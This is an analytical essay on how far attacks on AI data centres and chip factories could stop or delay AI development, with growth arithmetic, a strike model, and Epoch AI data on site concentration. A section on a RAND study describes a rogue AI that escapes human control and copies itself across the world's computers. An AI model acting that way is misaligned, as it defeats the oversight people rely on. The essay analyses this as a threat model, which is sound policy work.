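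Missing a secret site would hardly matter to most attackers. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.6% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was running at the end of 2025. But it is also roughly what OpenAI had two years earlier, so an attacker who wanted to end AI research everywhere could fail by missing one such cluster.

Some proposed treaties would treat far less computing as dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a limit. The strictest would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of what a recent leading model takes. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the hundred chips in that container would reach 10^24 in under ten months.

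Spreading training over many small sites would make hiding easier still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the growing success of this approach makes it harder for inspectors to find undeclared clusters. But it also says whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip are likely to remain useful even if the clusters are small. An attacker with good informants and sales records might therefore find sites that satellites could not detect.

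Hiding a site protects it only from attacks that require knowing where the target is. If the site uses the same software as everyone else, a fault that spreads with that software could disable it even if the attacker never learns that it exists. Its owner could prevent this by cutting it off from outside networks, and would have good reason to do so anyway to keep it secret.

### Knowing which project to attack

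Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing inside. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, considers this the most serious weakness of MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that a state might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, perhaps starting a war, or might miss a real breakthrough and act too late.

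He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival has understood them.
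- Development is spread over many organisations and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen developers of leading models in the United States alone.
- Spying is itself provocative, since the same access that lets a state monitor a project also lets it steal the results.

Only the third of Arnold's reasons bears directly on whether an attacker can reach all of a rival's AI compute. A state that wanted to destroy all of it would not need to know which data centre held the most advanced project. Arnold's other reasons matter to a state that wants to attack selectively, which is what MAIM recommends. If that state cannot tell which project is dangerous, it has to choose between doing nothing and attacking much more widely. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to prevent this dilemma. Without inspections, a state that set out to hit one target could end up needing to reach most of the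 rival's data centres.

Wildeford and Delaney emphasise that an attack might fail. A nuclear missile is almost certain to destroy its target, and both sides know it. Nobody has tried to stop a major AI project by sabotage, and the project might have hidden or underground sites, or several places where it could continue. A government unsure of success has less reason to risk retaliation, so its threat to attack is less believable. They suggest that the United States could increase that doubt by making it hard for an enemy to work out where to strike.

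A reader defending MAIM replied in the comments that states can monitor and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of compute. This reply covers only centralised projects, so the disagreement is largely about how long the leading projects will have to be centralised.

### Governments against a rogue AI

Governments might also attack AI computing to stop an AI that has escaped human control. Vermeer (2025) considers this case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He imagines an AI that has spread to computers around the world and threatens humanity, and asks what the United States could do about it alone, at short notice and on a global scale.

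Vermeer leaves out strikes on data centres and power supplies, because a first look suggested that they would be hard to extend to the whole world. He examines three other options and does not find any of them reliable:

- **Nuclear explosions high above the Earth**, which produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Buildings would weaken the pulse to an extent that nobody can predict. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions, and other nuclear powers might take them for the start of a nuclear war.
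- **Shutting down the internet.** The network has too many alternative routes for anyone to cut them all in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to help them coordinate.
- **Releasing specialised AI programs** to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these relatively more likely to work, but they do not exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

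The attacker in this study is one of the most powerful states, and it is willing to accept severe damage to its own economy. It still has no dependable way of reaching everything, which is good evidence for the coverage argument. But the study is preliminary, and it dismisses strikes on data centres in a footnote. Its target is also an AI that can copy itself, which is harder to destroy than AI compute because it may survive on a few machines the attack misses.

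Vermeer also excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would need lengthy coordination with other countries. These exclusions matter because a government does not have to break into a data centre whose operator is willing to switch it off. Operators and governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could raise the odds of success at many sites together, and Vermeer concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would make other options available. A hostile state could not count on such help, so the diversity of owners is a much greater obstacle to it than to a coalition of the owners' own governments.

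### Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU

The most extreme version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that whoever first builds a powerful AI safely will have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs".

Yudkowsky says that he does not advocate destroying all GPUs. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and calls it a mild overestimate. The AI would have to design nanomachines, devices built at the scale of molecules, and send them out to find GPUs wherever they were. He thinks people are nowhere near being able to do this themselves, and that an AI capable of it would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe. The attack would also have to succeed within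 a few attempts because, he writes, other people would notice a thousand failed ones. The warning effect would therefore apply even to an attacker far more capable than any state.

The best-known proposal to destroy all AI hardware, in *AGI Ruin*, was never a claim that anyone could do it with existing means. It also does not show that disabling 90% of the accelerators would take nanotechnology. *AGI Ruin* is an argument about AI safety and does not estimate how many GPUs a less capable attacker could reach, and "all GPUs" would include the graphics chips in home computers, which are much more scattered than the accelerators in data centres.

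### When partial coverage is enough

But few attackers need to reach all of this computing. An attacker who wants to punish or intimidate, as the Modern War Institute believes Iran did when it hit three Amazon sites in 2026, can choose the easiest targets.

To stop one leading project, an attacker has to disable enough of the compute that project uses. If the project uses four operators and the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all four is 41%, and the chance of disabling at least three is 82%. Losing three might be enough to halt a large training run. Spreading the work over more operators would help the project, and so would keeping the attacker from learning which ones it uses.

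Diversity gives a country little protection against losing most of its compute if the attacker has a good chance of disabling each group. In the example with ten groups, the chance of disabling at least six was 97%, even though the groups were fully independent. The country would have to defend itself by lowering the attacker's chance of success against each operator, through better security or early warning.

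Unequal shares also help the attacker. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so five successful operations, each against one company's whole fleet, could disable more than two thirds of it. If each operation has an 80% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 33%, three times the chance of reaching ten groups out of ten. An 80% chance of disabling a whole fleet is still a generous assumption about the attacker, because each of these companies has a large fleet spread over many sites.

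The coverage argument is most persuasive when the aim is to end AI development everywhere, or to wipe out an AI that can copy itself. An attacker with either aim can fail if a single cluster survives. The task also gets harder over time. Yudkowsky expected that, as hardware and algorithms improved, weaker actors with a smaller share of the world's compute would become able to build dangerous AI. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, as the compute needed for a dangerous capability shrinks, the search for hidden sites is the first part of treaty enforcement to break down. An attack that left 1% of today's compute running might set AI development back a long way now, but that same 1% would be more useful to its owners each year.

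## The case that attacks only buy time

If an attacker disabled most of the world's AI compute, manufacturers would still deliver new chips every month. Some researchers therefore accept that a strong state could do enormous damage but doubt that the damage would last. On this view, an attack can delay advanced AI but not prevent it. The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast the stock of compute is growing.

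### The arithmetic of a growing stock

Suppose the stock doubles every T months and a strike destroys a fraction f of it. What survives is as large as the whole stock was at some earlier date, so the strike has turned the clock back by:

immediate setback = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Losing half the stock costs one doubling time, losing three quarters costs two, and losing 90% costs 3.3.

New deliveries then start to fill the gap. If they continue as planned, the stock regains its old level after:

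recovery time = T × log₂(1 + f)

If a stock of chips doubles every T months, it would recover from a 90% loss in 0.93T months. Recovering from a strike that destroyed every chip would take T months, because the stock receives as many new chips in that time as it held before the strike.

Regaining the old level is not the same as catching up, since without the strike the stock would have kept growing. The destroyed chips stay missing until they would have worn out anyway, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. After t months, the stock trails the plan by:

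remaining setback = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f × 2^(−t/T)))

After two doubling times, for example, the planned stock is four times the original. The loss of 90% of the original stock then equals 22.5% of the planned stock, and the actual stock is only 0.37T behind plan.

Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months. At that rate, the formulas give these results:

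| Share destroyed | Immediate setback | Time to regain the old level | Setback left after one year | Setback left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 2.0 months | 0.6 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 6.1 months | 3.1 months | 1.0 month |
| 90% | 25 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 99% | 50 months | 7.5 months | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |

Destroying 99% of the stock instead of 50% adds less than two and a half months to the delay that remains a year later. Very high coverage is hard to achieve, and it is hardly worth the effort if deliveries continue. A strike that destroys 90% of the stock would keep it at least six months behind plan for about eight months. Delaney counts a six-month delay as a success.

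A rival would also struggle to take the lead through such attacks. China has about a seventh as much compute on its territory as the United States. If it destroyed 90% of the American stock, the United States would have somewhat less compute than China. But if new chips kept arriving in the same proportions, the United States would be ahead again in about two weeks.

These figures depend heavily on the growth rate, and the stock of AI computing cannot triple every year forever. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, the world would need 22 months to recover from a 90% loss and would still be almost 21 months behind plan after two years, so the same strike would do much more lasting harm at the end of the building boom than in the middle.

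### From lost chips to lost time

A country short of chips can still make progress, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If a new method halves the calculations needed to train a model of a given quality, every existing chip becomes twice as useful for that purpose. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

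A quantitative model of missile strikes on American and Chinese AI compute, published in 2026, measures delay in these terms. It works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI of a given capability. The two targets are a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence, both as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines them.
2. It projects how much compute each country will have. Global growth comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and national shares and the sizes of clusters come mostly from Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental.
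3. It calculates how fast algorithms improve, using the AI Futures Project's own model of software progress. More compute means faster improvement, because researchers can run more experiments and can put more AI systems to work on the research.
4. It removes some of the compute and compares the date on which the country reaches the target with the date it would have reached it undisturbed.

Because of the third step, destroying the defender's chips slows its discovery of better algorithms as well as reducing its compute for training. But a strike cannot take away methods that researchers already know.

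The main conclusion is that strikes on compute would delay a determined country by one to five years. In no scenario did an attack in the last year before superintelligence cause a delay of more than three years, so delays longer than that come from earlier attacks.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, which provides a rough check on these numbers. A country that lost 90% of its compute and never made up the difference would have a tenth of the compute it had planned. The growth formula puts the resulting delay at 25 months if only chips count. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, regardless of the chip shortage, effective compute would grow ninefold a year and the delay would be just under 13 months. The three estimates roughly agree, but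 they all assume a permanent shortage, which a single strike would not cause.

### What different attacks achieve

In the model, the mildest attack destroys 50% to 90% of a country's current compute. This has very little effect on when the country reaches superintelligence, because each year adds more compute than the last and the new chips soon outnumber the lost ones.

An attack on chip production alone causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Very few factories make and package the most advanced chips, and the model's author thinks that destroying them would probably prevent more than 90% of new compute for years, even if their suppliers survived. The model limits the attack to the factories of Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC, so that only the United States, Taiwan and China are directly involved. The attack would also hurt China by leaving it fewer American-designed chips to smuggle.

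Stopping chip production is most effective early, while most of the compute a country will need is still unbuilt. Once the country has installed enough to develop dangerous AI, losing future chips matters much less. Governments would probably not see convincing evidence of dangerous AI until around that time, so they would have little reason to order the attack earlier.

Attacking existing compute and chip production together does not raise the peak delay much, but the attack remains effective until a later date. This is because a country that has lost most of its chips depends on new ones again, and the attack has also cut off their supply.

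In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys the chip factories and 90% of existing compute, then 90% of all new compute every month. Losing the factories prevents most new chips from being made, and the monthly strikes destroy most of the rest. This works far better than any other attack in the model, partly because each loss does more harm as less compute remains. A country that loses the first half of its compute may lose many of its less valuable experiments, but when little is left, further losses threaten work it cannot do without.

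The growth formula reproduces much of this pattern without any assumptions about software. The following setbacks are in compute alone, at the 2025 rate of growth, and assume that deliveries fall on the day of the attack:

| What the attack removes | Setback after one year | Setback after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 4 months | 1 month |
| 90% of new deliveries | 10 months | 18 months |
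| 90% of both | 25 months | 25 months |
| 90% of both, and 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 35 months | 43 months |

A strike on existing compute does the most damage on the first day. An attack on chip deliveries does almost no damage at first, because the machines already running are untouched, but the compute shortfall grows for as long as the factories stay shut. Only attacks that keep new chips from arriving cause delays of more than a year, so the speed of rebuilding is very important.

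### How many targets an attacker would have to hit

The model's author expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets, counting large clusters and chip factories, and calls this estimate conservative. A target may consist of several buildings that the attacker has to destroy separately. The count also assumes that companies will keep putting most of their chips in a few very large sites, and it would rise if they spread them out.

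Several dozen targets is a small number for a major air campaign but a very large one for a limited action between nuclear powers. A government that destroyed one or two sites could present this as a warning and offer to negotiate, but it could hardly do that after bombing dozens of sites in its rival's territory. Attacks of that size are on the top rung of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder. If the strike model is right, physical attacks that might seem limited enough to avoid a war are too small to cause a long delay.

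Attacking the other side's compute would be harder for China than for the United States. American compute is spread over more targets than Chinese compute, and China's armed forces are less able to fight far from home, so the model's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China also relies so heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, that it would damage its own growth by attacking America's supply. If the United States then struck back in kind, China would end up further behind than it started. This is a problem for MAIM, because China currently has the most reason to want the leader stopped.

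### Giving the surviving compute to one developer

The government of a country under attack could take surviving machines from shops, banks and smaller AI companies and give them to the leading developer. In the strike model, the government gives that developer nine tenths of the surviving compute in the same month as the attack, and nine tenths of any compute built afterwards. The developer stops serving customers and uses all its compute for AI research.

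Concentrating a country's compute on a single project almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on existing compute and chip production. An attack on production alone can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would otherwise have had. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, the American government might be alarmed enough to concentrate the whole country's compute on one project.

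A rough calculation shows how this can happen. OpenAI used at most about 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of it was in the United States, that was about a fifth of the American total. OpenAI spent roughly half of its compute on research, so about a tenth of the country's compute was going into that company's AI research. Now suppose an attack destroys part of the American stock and the government reassigns nine tenths of the rest to OpenAI's research:

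| American compute destroyed | Research compute after reassignment, as a share of the old national total | Compared with before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 4.5 times as much |
| 80% | 18% | 1.8 times as much |
| 90% | 9% | Slightly less |
| 95% | 4.5% | Less than half |

The attacker would have to destroy about 89% of the country's compute before OpenAI's research lost any. By this calculation, an attacker who destroyed 80% would nearly double the resources of the project they most wanted to stop.

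The calculation makes the defender's position look stronger than it is in several ways. It treats machines as interchangeable, although a developer can't easily pool chips that differ in make, location and software. It assumes that the government has the legal power and the will to take over private property within weeks. It also ignores the harm to everyone else, since businesses, hospitals and the armed forces would lose AI services that they may have come to depend on. A country might accept this for a few months in a war, but less readily for years.

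The fears that would lead a rival to strike, such as a belief that superintelligence is close, would also lead the defender to concentrate its compute before any attack. The defender would then have no reserve to reassign afterwards, so it would suffer most of the delay. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington research organisation CSIS, already expects China to concentrate its compute. It predicts clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, intended to let at least one Chinese developer come close to matching American ones in training leading models. At present, reassignment is therefore more useful to the United States, where compute is plentiful and spread across many companies.

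Concentrating compute in a few large clusters would also leave fewer targets for the next strike. The model's delay figures do not reflect this, because they depend on the share of compute destroyed, not on the number of sites that held it.

### How far to trust the model

The strike model probably understates the delay in one respect, because it assumes that the attacked country keeps to its original building schedule at any cost. Its author concedes that investors and insurers would be wary of expensive buildings that an enemy had promised to destroy. Governments might pay instead, but five companies alone planned to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, and a treasury would have to find comparable sums, possibly during a war. If deliveries fell by half after a 90% strike, the stock would be almost nine months behind plan after two years, compared with about one month if deliveries continued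 in full.

The model also counts only the loss of chips and the factories that make them. An attacker could target other things an AI project needs, such as its staff, data or stored AI models, which would lengthen the delay. The model's author expects that a state determined to prevent superintelligence would eventually have to widen its attacks in this way. That would cause more deaths and raise the risk of a general war.

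Another simplification favours the attacker. The model takes the share of compute destroyed as given, so every strike in it succeeds. A real attacker would miss some targets, fail to find others and lose aircraft or missiles to air defences. Anyone who uses the results to judge whether an attack is worth attempting has to multiply them by the chance of destroying that share.

The effect on software is harder to judge. In the model, algorithmic progress slows when compute falls, but nobody knows how much it would really slow. If good ideas come mainly from skilled people with modest computers, a country could keep improving its algorithms after losing most of its chips, and the true delay would be shorter than in the model. A shortage might even push researchers to find more efficient methods. The delay would be longer than in the model if progress depends on large experiments. It would also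 be longer if some improvements work only on very large clusters, because in the model a gain in efficiency is equally useful at every scale.

The model also assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A late attack gains no more than three years mainly because algorithms improve so quickly during the explosion that the country soon needs far less compute than it lost. Without an explosion, superintelligence would probably take longer and require much more hardware. An attack on chip factories would then cause a longer delay, since most of the necessary chips would still have to be made. A single strike on existing compute would matter even less, because the country would have more time to replace its losses before reaching superintelligence.

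Finally, the growth forecast matters for the same reason as in the formulas. The model's author expects power shortages and limits on chip production to slow construction eventually. If this happens sooner than forecast, lost chips will take longer to replace and every kind of attack will look more effective.

Some of these errors would make the estimate too high and others too low, and some could be large, so the figure of one to five years is only a reasonable guess. Two findings look more reliable because they follow from rapid growth alone. Destroying existing compute once has little lasting effect, and stopping new compute from being built has a much larger one. Neither finding applies if the attack frightens investors or governments into stopping construction.

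The model also leaves out cyberattacks, sanctions and other measures short of bombing, so it can't be used to judge whether they would slow a rival down, as its author acknowledges. But hackers who disable machines without destroying them would have to keep getting back in, because the owner doesn't need to replace anything. Developers would learn of each method and fix the weakness it used, and after a few incidents they might disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks.

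### Whether a delay is worth having

An attack that only delays AI development could still achieve what supporters of deterrence, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, want. A few years might be enough for researchers to learn how to control very capable AI, for a weaker state to protect itself, or for governments to reach an agreement.

Three years is a long time compared with some forecasts of AI progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how slowing AI down affects its dangers, uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. That figure assumes developers work at full speed. A three-year delay would triple the time available.

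How much the delay improves safety depends on how developers use it. In the same study, a developer working at full speed uses half of its compute to make its AI more capable and 5% to make it safe. If a strike left the developer with a tenth of its compute, it would need to use half of what remained to keep safety research at its old level. A company or government trying to recover from an attack, and afraid of another, seems unlikely to do that and more likely to cut whatever does not help it catch up.

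Waiting longer also has dangers. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a risk that builds up with every month that people use a powerful model. Waiting reduces the total danger only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra months of exposure. An attack might easily meet this condition if it hits a project that is about to produce something dangerous, but it might not if it leaves a dangerous model running and interrupts only the work on its successor.

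The study also points out that compute keeps accumulating while a developer pauses, so the developer has more of it for the later stages. Sabotage that stops a project without damaging its chips or the supply of new ones would have the same effect. The developer would lose some months, then resume with a larger cluster and make up part of the lost time. Destroying hardware avoids this effect but is much more provocative.

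A state that feared domination by a rival might care less about AI safety than about its own defences. Wildeford thinks adversaries could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep the ability to retaliate, even against a country with superior AI. An attack that delayed the rival by a few years would give them time to do so. But this also weakens the reason for attacking, since a state that can protect its nuclear forces is in less danger from falling behind. Wildeford also notes that China could very likely steal an American model under present security, and so might keep up even if its own industry could not. Spying is much less risky than a missile strike, and an attack might prompt American developers to tighten their security enough to prevent it.

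The strike model paper argues that time gained by force would be worth less than time gained in other ways. A bombed country has good reason to see its attacker as an enemy, and will be less inclined to treat it generously if it later wins the race. In the meantime, it would probably move its projects into dispersed and hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and look for capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Safety researchers would then work in secret, with less outside scrutiny, for people whose first concern was winning.

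Secrecy would also make a later agreement harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. To find anything smaller, inspectors would need help from the country's own authorities, who could examine sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and order owners to report every cluster of more than 16 H100s. A government that feared another strike would be reluctant to help anyone list its clusters.

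According to the draft, however, inspectors would probably locate large sites within days or weeks, so a country that rebuilt them could be attacked again. It could avoid this by using smaller sites, but training would then be slower or more difficult. The threat of a second attack might therefore give the attacker some lasting benefit, even if the attack never happened.

Supporters hope for a negotiated outcome. China, for instance, might threaten strikes to obtain inspections of American data centres, though the United States would surely demand the same access in return. A nuclear-armed state with no AI industry could similarly threaten both countries' projects. It would have no data centres to lose, and the threat might gain it more time to bargain. In either case, MIRI's objection to MAIM would apply: a government that still expected to win might simply accept a three-year delay.

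*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, compared with high if the United States races ahead or governments mostly leave companies alone. But it rates the risk of war in that world as high. Security there would also have to be good enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, yet poor enough for rival states to watch each other's projects and interfere with them. An actual attack would give every developer a reason to strengthen its security beyond that level.

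That research agenda also warns that learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades. If so, a delay of one to five years would not be nearly enough, and a strike would be worthwhile only if governments used the time to agree on a much longer halt. They would have to negotiate that halt with a country that had just lost most of its computing industry to an attack and was already working to replace it.

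## How concentrated AI compute is, and whether its work can be spread out

The strike model's count of several dozen targets is based on the assumption that companies keep most of their chips in a few very large sites. Data that Epoch AI gathered in 2026 can be used to check this for the United States and, much more roughly, for China. The effect of losing a site also depends on whether developers can move its work elsewhere or divide it among several sites in advance.

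### The largest sites

In late 2026, the five data centres with the most compute were all in the United States and had five different owners, according to Epoch AI:

| Data centre | Owner of the hardware | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
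| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

These five have 28% of the electric power capacity for computing at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If electric power is a fair guide to compute, the five sites hold about 13% of the world total, or between 8% and 22% across that interval. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, destroying all five would cost their owners roughly $170 billion and leave most of the world's AI compute running.

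Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, double about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the largest sites have probably grown slightly faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the present capacity of Colossus 2.

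A large site may not work as a single cluster, because its buildings may lack fast links between them or its owner may divide the machines among many jobs and customers. For example, SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2. An attack on such a site would hurt several developers at once but might not stop any of them.

### Owners, users and countries

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together raised their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Concentrated ownership helps an intruder who can reach a company's whole fleet at once, but it doesn't help an attacker with missiles, who has to hit the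 chips where they are.

The developers of the most advanced models use less of the world's compute than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
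| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. An attacker could therefore stop all five developers and leave more than 60% of the world's AI compute intact. Companies use the rest to recommend videos, place advertisements, answer search queries and serve cloud customers.

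Most of these developers also depend on their competitors or on companies that supply their competitors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. An attack on Google's fleet would hit both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have the machines it rents from Amazon.

The United States is far ahead of other countries on every measure, while China's share depends on what analysts count. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the five big American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that chips delivered to Chinese territory make up about 10%. Human Progress reports that an older dataset, which covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in early 2025,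 put China's share at 15% and the United States' at 75%.

China's largest known sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's compute. It has 170 megawatts of power capacity for its computers, so its Huawei chips need about two and a half times as much capacity as Colossus 2's chips for the same compute. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026.

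### How many sites hold half of a country's compute

Epoch AI's June 2026 table of individual sites lists 35 American sites that were operating on 11 June. By a rough count, they held 7.2 million H100-equivalents, with half of that at the seven largest sites and 90% at the 24 largest.

But those 35 sites held only part of the country's compute. Chip designers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of Epoch AI's notes to the table. If 72% of them went to the United States, the country had about 14.5 million, not counting chips sold in 2026. On that estimate, the 35 sites together held just under half of the national total.

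To disable 90%, an attacker would have had to find another 5.9 million H100-equivalents at sites outside the table. That would have meant hitting about 60 sites if they averaged 100,000 each, or almost 300 if they averaged 20,000.

| Share the attacker wants to disable | Of the compute at the 35 tracked American sites | Of all American AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7 sites | More than 35 sites |
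| 90% | 24 sites | Roughly 95 to 330 sites |

The accuracy of the right-hand column depends on the estimate of how much American AI compute Epoch AI's database covers. At the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the database would now include nearly all of it, and about a dozen sites might hold half. At the bottom, all 99 sites together would hold less than half. On the central estimate, the strike model's several dozen targets would be about enough to disable half of American compute, but not 90%.

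Too few Chinese sites are publicly known for a similar count. China had between 1 million and 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending on whether its share was 5% or 10%. If no site was larger than Zhangbei, half of that total would have occupied at least four sites at the lower figure and at least eight at the higher one. China may well have larger sites that outsiders haven't identified, which would lower these minimums.

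### What the datasets miss

Most of the sites missing from Epoch AI's data are small. Epoch AI generally looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and that began operating in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many smaller and older ones. It also has trouble with some of Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. Because it searched for the largest sites first, it has probably missed few that are larger than those it found. These omissions tend to make American compute look more concentrated than it is.

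The growth of the database fits this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the first version in November 2025, with 13 sites that held about 15% of the world's compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI. The next 13 additions raised coverage by only two percentage points. Growth in the world's total compute over those months held the percentage down, but the new entries must still have been much smaller on average than the first 13.

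In China, though, the missing sites may be large. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Epoch AI has a separate database of over 500 clusters, last updated in March 2026, but it publishes the Chinese entries only in anonymous form, according to its *GPU Clusters*. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since trade records are consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

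The figures are approximate even for sites in the database. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It often has to infer which chips a site contains from what the owner was buying at the time, and it may not know who uses those chips.

### Separate sites in the same region

The number of sites can overstate the number of independent targets. Of the 99 sites in the database, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Companies choose such places for their good power lines and fibre-optic networks, and several data centres may rely on the same ones. A regional blackout, damaged cable route or water shortage could then affect many owners at once.

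Backup generators and on-site power plants would limit the effect of a blackout, and the grid operator would try to restore supply. Shared infrastructure therefore makes it easier to interrupt many sites than to destroy them.

Keeping sites close together can reduce the benefit of spreading out. A company that moves half its machines to a second site 20 kilometres away has protected itself against losing all of them to a fire or a single missile, but probably not against a failure of the regional grid. Protecting against a grid failure requires putting the sites farther apart, which makes it harder for them to work together on training.

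### Why developers keep training chips together

A large model does not fit on one AI chip, so developers split it across many. As the model processes a piece of text, each group of chips passes its partial results to the next, and chips that share a layer combine their results before continuing. These exchanges happen many times in a single training step.

Developers also run many copies of the model at once, each on different text. In each step, every copy calculates how its parameters should change to reduce its errors. In ordinary training, the copies average these proposed changes, known as gradients, and all apply the same result. No copy can start the next step until the slowest has finished and the average has arrived.

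Distance slows both kinds of exchange. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre. If the chips had to send results that far for each layer of a 100-layer model, and again for each layer on the way back through it, the delay alone would add a second to every training step. So developers keep each copy of the model inside one site, where cables are short, and send only the gradients between sites.

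Gradients are large, but sites need to exchange them only once per training step, so training one model at several sites is practical if the links between them are fast enough. If the links are too slow, developers can have the sites communicate less often.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind described a way of doing this in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works as follows:

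1. The developer sends every site the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records everything it has learned in that round.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the starting model, usually with momentum, which means adding part of the previous rounds' changes to keep the model moving in a consistent direction.
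6. Every site continues from the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, if θ is the model at the start of a round and θᵢ is site i's version at the end, the average difference across k sites is:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k

Without momentum, the new model is simply θ − Δ, the average of all the sites' versions.

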